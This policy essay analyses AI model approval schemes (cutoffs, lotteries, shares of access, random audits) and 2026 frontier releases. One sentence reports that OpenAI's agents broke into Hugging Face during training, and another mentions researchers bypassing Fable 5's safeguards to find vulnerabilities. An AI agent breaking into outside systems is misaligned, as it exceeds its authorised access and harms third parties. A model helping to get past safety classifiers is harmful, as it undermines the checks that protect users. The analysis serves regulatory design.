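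The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified what it would do at that level.

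GPT-6 Astra provided the first case. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was pausing internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that by August 18 OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that it would revise the framework. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

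OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company had delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also tie thresholds to safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines its critical levels by the risk a model would pose without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches those levels and explicitly judges whether the risk is acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. The May 2025 version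 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place and completed a follow-up assessment. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026 and added published reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.3, in effect since May 2026, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

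Safeguards can remove the need for an upper limit on capability. In the earlier example, suppose they halve the harms but also block legitimate work worth 3. Approving the system with skill 3.5 is then worth 14 − 6.125 − 3 − 3 = 1.875, instead of −1.25 without safeguards. The system with skill 2 is better without them, since they would lower its value from 1 to zero. The evaluator should therefore reject the weakest system, approve the middle one as it is and approve the strongest with safeguards.

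The copying problem remains, because the strongest system can still score 2 and avoid the safeguards. Its developer gains less from this than if a high score meant refusal, but still has a reason to do it, because safeguards take time and drive away customers. OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out a capability weakens that incentive further, since a low score alone is then not enough to avoid safeguards. But capabilities may become hard to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It chose to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

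## Whether a deployment decision can be left to chance

An institution that runs a lottery has to meet several conditions. In the four-applicant example, the school announces its odds before anyone starts work, keeps to them once the scores are in, and gives each applicant a single draw. It also makes the same decision about many people, so the luck averages out. A body that decides which AI models may be released would struggle to meet most of these conditions.

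### Keeping to the odds

When a score of 1.0 brings a 90% chance of admission, only skilled applicants submit one, and each is worth 0.5 to the school. Once the scores are in, the school could raise its payoff from 0.225 to 0.25 by admitting all of them. But if applicants expect a score of 1.0 to guarantee admission, the less skilled applicant with the large budget submits one again, and the payoff drops to 0.15.

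A lottery helps only if a binding rule makes the school reject some applicants it would rather admit. A school that is free to decide after seeing the scores will randomise only if it is indifferent between admitting and rejecting, so applicants with that score must be worth zero to it on average. In the example, the three applicants who would score 1.0 are worth 0.2 each on average, so the school would admit them all.

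A school that holds the lottery every year has some reason to keep its promise. Breaking it would gain the school 0.025 once but lose it 0.075 in every later year, provided that later applicants notice. With thousands of applicants they would, because the share admitted would be visibly above 90%. An evaluator that decides on one model at a time gives outsiders much less evidence. Even an honest 90% lottery would accept 28 models in a row about 5% of the time, so a broken promise could go unnoticed for years unless the draw were public.

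Public draws would not make refusals easier to defend. The developer of a refused model could correctly point out that the evaluator believes the model is good. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for mandatory vetting, argues that clearance is valuable only if it reflects a judgement on the evidence, and it asks for predictability and equal treatment. Announced odds would give equally good models an equal chance, but one might be released and the other refused. Third Way already objects to such unequal treatment in the US government's 2026 decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Third Way considers similar in capability.

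### One score, several draws

If each draw succeeds with probability 0.9, a score entered in two independent draws succeeds at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²). The less skilled applicant with the large budget needs effort of 0.909 to reach a score of 1.0. A second draw that requires no extra effort raises this applicant's payoff from −0.009 to 0.081, so the applicant is no longer deterred from seeking that score.

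A second draw reduces the school's payoff even more under the better rule, q/1.1. Less skilled applicants then do best with an effort of 0.5, which both of them can manage. That gives them a score of 0.55 and a 75% chance of getting in at least once. Skilled applicants aim for a score of about 0.8 and get in 92% of the time. The school's payoff falls from 0.239 to 0.081, well below the 0.15 from a plain cutoff.

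If the school expects applicants to draw repeatedly, it can lower the odds of admission on each draw. The table shows the highest odds at a score of 1.0 that still deter less skilled applicants, and what the school gets if skilled applicants draw only once.

| Draws the school guards against | Highest odds per draw | School's payoff if skilled applicants draw once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.227 |
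| 2 | 0.698 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0 |

In the last row, skilled applicants don't apply either, because reaching 1.0 takes effort of 0.5 and a single draw is no longer worth that effort. So a rule strict enough to deter an applicant with four entries also deters an honest applicant with one.

A school can check that nobody applies twice, but it is often unclear whether two AI models should count as the same applicant. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day in June 2026 as separate products with different safeguards, although they share one underlying model. A developer could also retrain a model slightly and submit it under another name. If each submission required all the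 effort again, the deterrent would survive, since the developer would lose a little on average with every attempt. But a near-identical version inherits months of tuning, so the developer only has to rerun the test.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national databases to which developers would report frontier models before public deployment. The evaluator could use such a database to group related versions of a model and give each group one draw.

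Even then, the evaluator would have to limit resubmissions. Suppose it draws one secret number for the group, which fixes the score needed to pass, and lets the developer try again with a higher score. The developer could then add effort a little at a time and stop as soon as the model passed. Under q/1.1, the less skilled applicant with the large budget would always pass, with average effort of only 0.5. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to refuse copies and, for some time, improved versions too, including some with real improvements.

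### Few decisions, each of them large

If 1,000 applicants score 1.0 and each has a 90.9% chance of a place, the school will admit about 909, give or take nine. There are too few frontier AI models for chance to average out in this way. *Certified Safe*, a proposal to certify AI models much as aviation regulators certify aircraft designs, counts the small number of relevant models as an advantage of approval regulation, but it is a drawback for a lottery.

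In the example, a cautious evaluator with only one decision might still prefer the lottery. If the applicant is equally likely to be any of the four, a cutoff of 1.0 accepts a less skilled one 25% of the time, while the lottery rule q/1.1 never does. The lottery's only mistake is to reject the skilled applicant with the small budget, which happens about 2% of the time. Its outcomes are therefore better on average and less variable than the cutoff's.

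That comparison assumes the evaluator knows the lower skill level, which is hard to learn from few cases. A school can track how thousands of former students did, but developers release only a handful of frontier models a year, and each generation differs from the last. A modest error about the weaker applicants' skill is enough to make the lottery worse than a cutoff.

The size of each decision also matters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a draw went against such a model, all of them would lose it at once, and another model's luck in the draw would not make up for that loss. The fixed quota that Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest for schools would not help, because admitting 91% of a single model would require dividing up access to it.

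### Granting a share of access instead

The most promising way to adapt the lottery is to treat the acceptance probability as a share of access. Instead of having a 90% chance of full release, a model would be guaranteed release to 90% of users, for 90% of uses or for 90% of its commercial life. If the developer's revenue and the value to society are both proportional to access, the calculation does not change. The developer of the less skilled system would get 0.9 for effort of 0.909 and would still stay away. The evaluator would still get 0.225.

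Shares also avoid several of the lottery's problems. Anyone can see whether a limit is in force, and equally good models get equal treatment. A developer gains nothing by submitting a second version if the evaluator applies one limit to all of that developer's related models. With separate limits, the developer could serve 90% of users with one version and the rest with another. The commitment problem remains and may get worse, because the evaluator has to resist temptation only once with a lottery but faces daily requests to lift a limit on a model that everyone knows to be good.

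Limiting the period may be the simplest version. If a model earns revenue evenly over 12 months, losing 9.1% of it means a delay of about 33 days. If revenue starts high and declines steadily to nothing over the year, a 17-day delay at the start loses the same share. Both delays are manageable, but they assume that acceptance is worth barely more than the effort. If acceptance were worth ten times as much, the delay would have to be about 11 of the 12 months.

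The incentive also weakens if a developer gets much of the prize from any release. Suppose half of the prize comes from the publicity and investment that follow acceptance, and the other half is proportional to access. A 90% share of access is then worth 95% of the prize, so the developer of the less skilled system enters. Only a share below 82% would deter it. Limiting the release to the customers who pay the most would have a similar effect, since it would exclude many users but reduce revenue only a little.

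For the evaluator, the equivalence fails when harm isn't proportional to the number of users. A poor accounting model does roughly half as much damage with half as many users, but one attacker with a dangerous model may be enough to cause the full harm. If any one of 20 would-be attackers could do all the damage, and a random tenth of users get access, there is an 88% chance that at least one attacker gets it. Choosing trusted users works much better than choosing at random, but then the protection comes from knowing who the users are.

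Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, rules out granting only a share of access. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them and run the model indefinitely, so 90% access soon becomes full access. An evaluator could still use a lottery to decide whether the developer may publish, but could not undo publication.

### What the 2026 release decisions rested on

Several releases in 2026 were partial, which makes them the nearest real cases to compare with a lottery.

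On June 26, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of what it called trusted partners (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI, 2026). Washington approved all of the roughly 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Officials were therefore choosing individual customers rather than selecting them at random.

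OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack "under the conditions tested". OpenAI still chose a phased release, partly because "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". It also reported that all three models scored higher on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, when they reasoned for longer, but it did not tie the release to any level of test compute.

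*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the restriction ended after technical testing and talks with OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI first widened the preview globally and set the public launch of all three models for July 9. The limited phase lasted 13 days, or 3.6% of a year. In the example, that would be too short to work as a deterrent even if the prize barely exceeded the effort. But OpenAI had other reasons for the preview, including finding out whether its safeguards would obstruct legitimate work. In the school model, a score of 1.0 already proves skill under the lottery, so the school would learn nothing from a trial period.

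The Anthropic case began with a full release on June 9. Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was released to selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. In a statement that day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

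Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The government restored Mythos to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns. Third Way says the administration never explained its decision.

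When Fable returned on July 1, Anthropic let most subscribers put up to half of their weekly usage allowance toward it for the first week. This cap limited each customer's use within a subscription, and Anthropic did not link it to a test result, so it only superficially resembles a share of access. The dispute was about how well the safeguards worked, which a benchmark score at any level of compute would not have settled.

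Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced the model on October 28 and described its cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art. The first users were a group of cybersecurity defenders (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). On November 10, Google opened the model to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month. Access depended first on a user's profession and later on payment.

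None of the published accounts mentions a random draw or a rule based on test compute. Still, developers who don't know the criteria may feel they are in a lottery. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". If every developer expected a one-in-ten chance of being blocked whatever it did, effort would change just as it does under the flat 90% lottery. But this holds only if the risk is the same for everybody, and Third Way worries that clearance could depend on a developer's relationship with the White House. A developer with a weak model and good connections might put its chances at 95%, which is enough to make entering worthwhile.

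### Putting the chance in the audit

There appear to be no published proposals to approve AI models by lottery. Current proposals differ mainly on who should judge the evidence and what should happen when a model fails a test. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, while under OpenAI's the evaluator could not block deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). ARI wants minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks.

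Using chance to choose which models to check could be more defensible. Suppose the evaluator in the four-applicant example accepts scores of 1.0 or more but audits a random 10% of the models that pass. It reruns the test on those models itself, with effort of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.75, which only skilled systems can reach. The less skilled system with the large budget then has a 90% chance of acceptance, just too low to justify effort of 0.909. The evaluator gets the full 0.25, more than the best lottery offers, and never has to refuse a model it believes is good.

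This still takes some commitment, because if the threat of an audit works, the audits will find nothing and someone will propose cutting them to save money. But keeping a few audits going is easier than turning away good models. Repeated submissions can even help the evaluator. If one failed audit disqualifies all of a developer's related versions, a developer that submits ten of them has only a 35% chance of avoiding an audit.

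The evaluator has to audit more often when acceptance is worth more. If acceptance is worth ten units of effort, the evaluator has to audit about 91% of the models that pass, so it might as well test them all. A penalty for failing an audit would lower this rate. With a penalty of 90 units, auditing slightly more than 9% would be enough.
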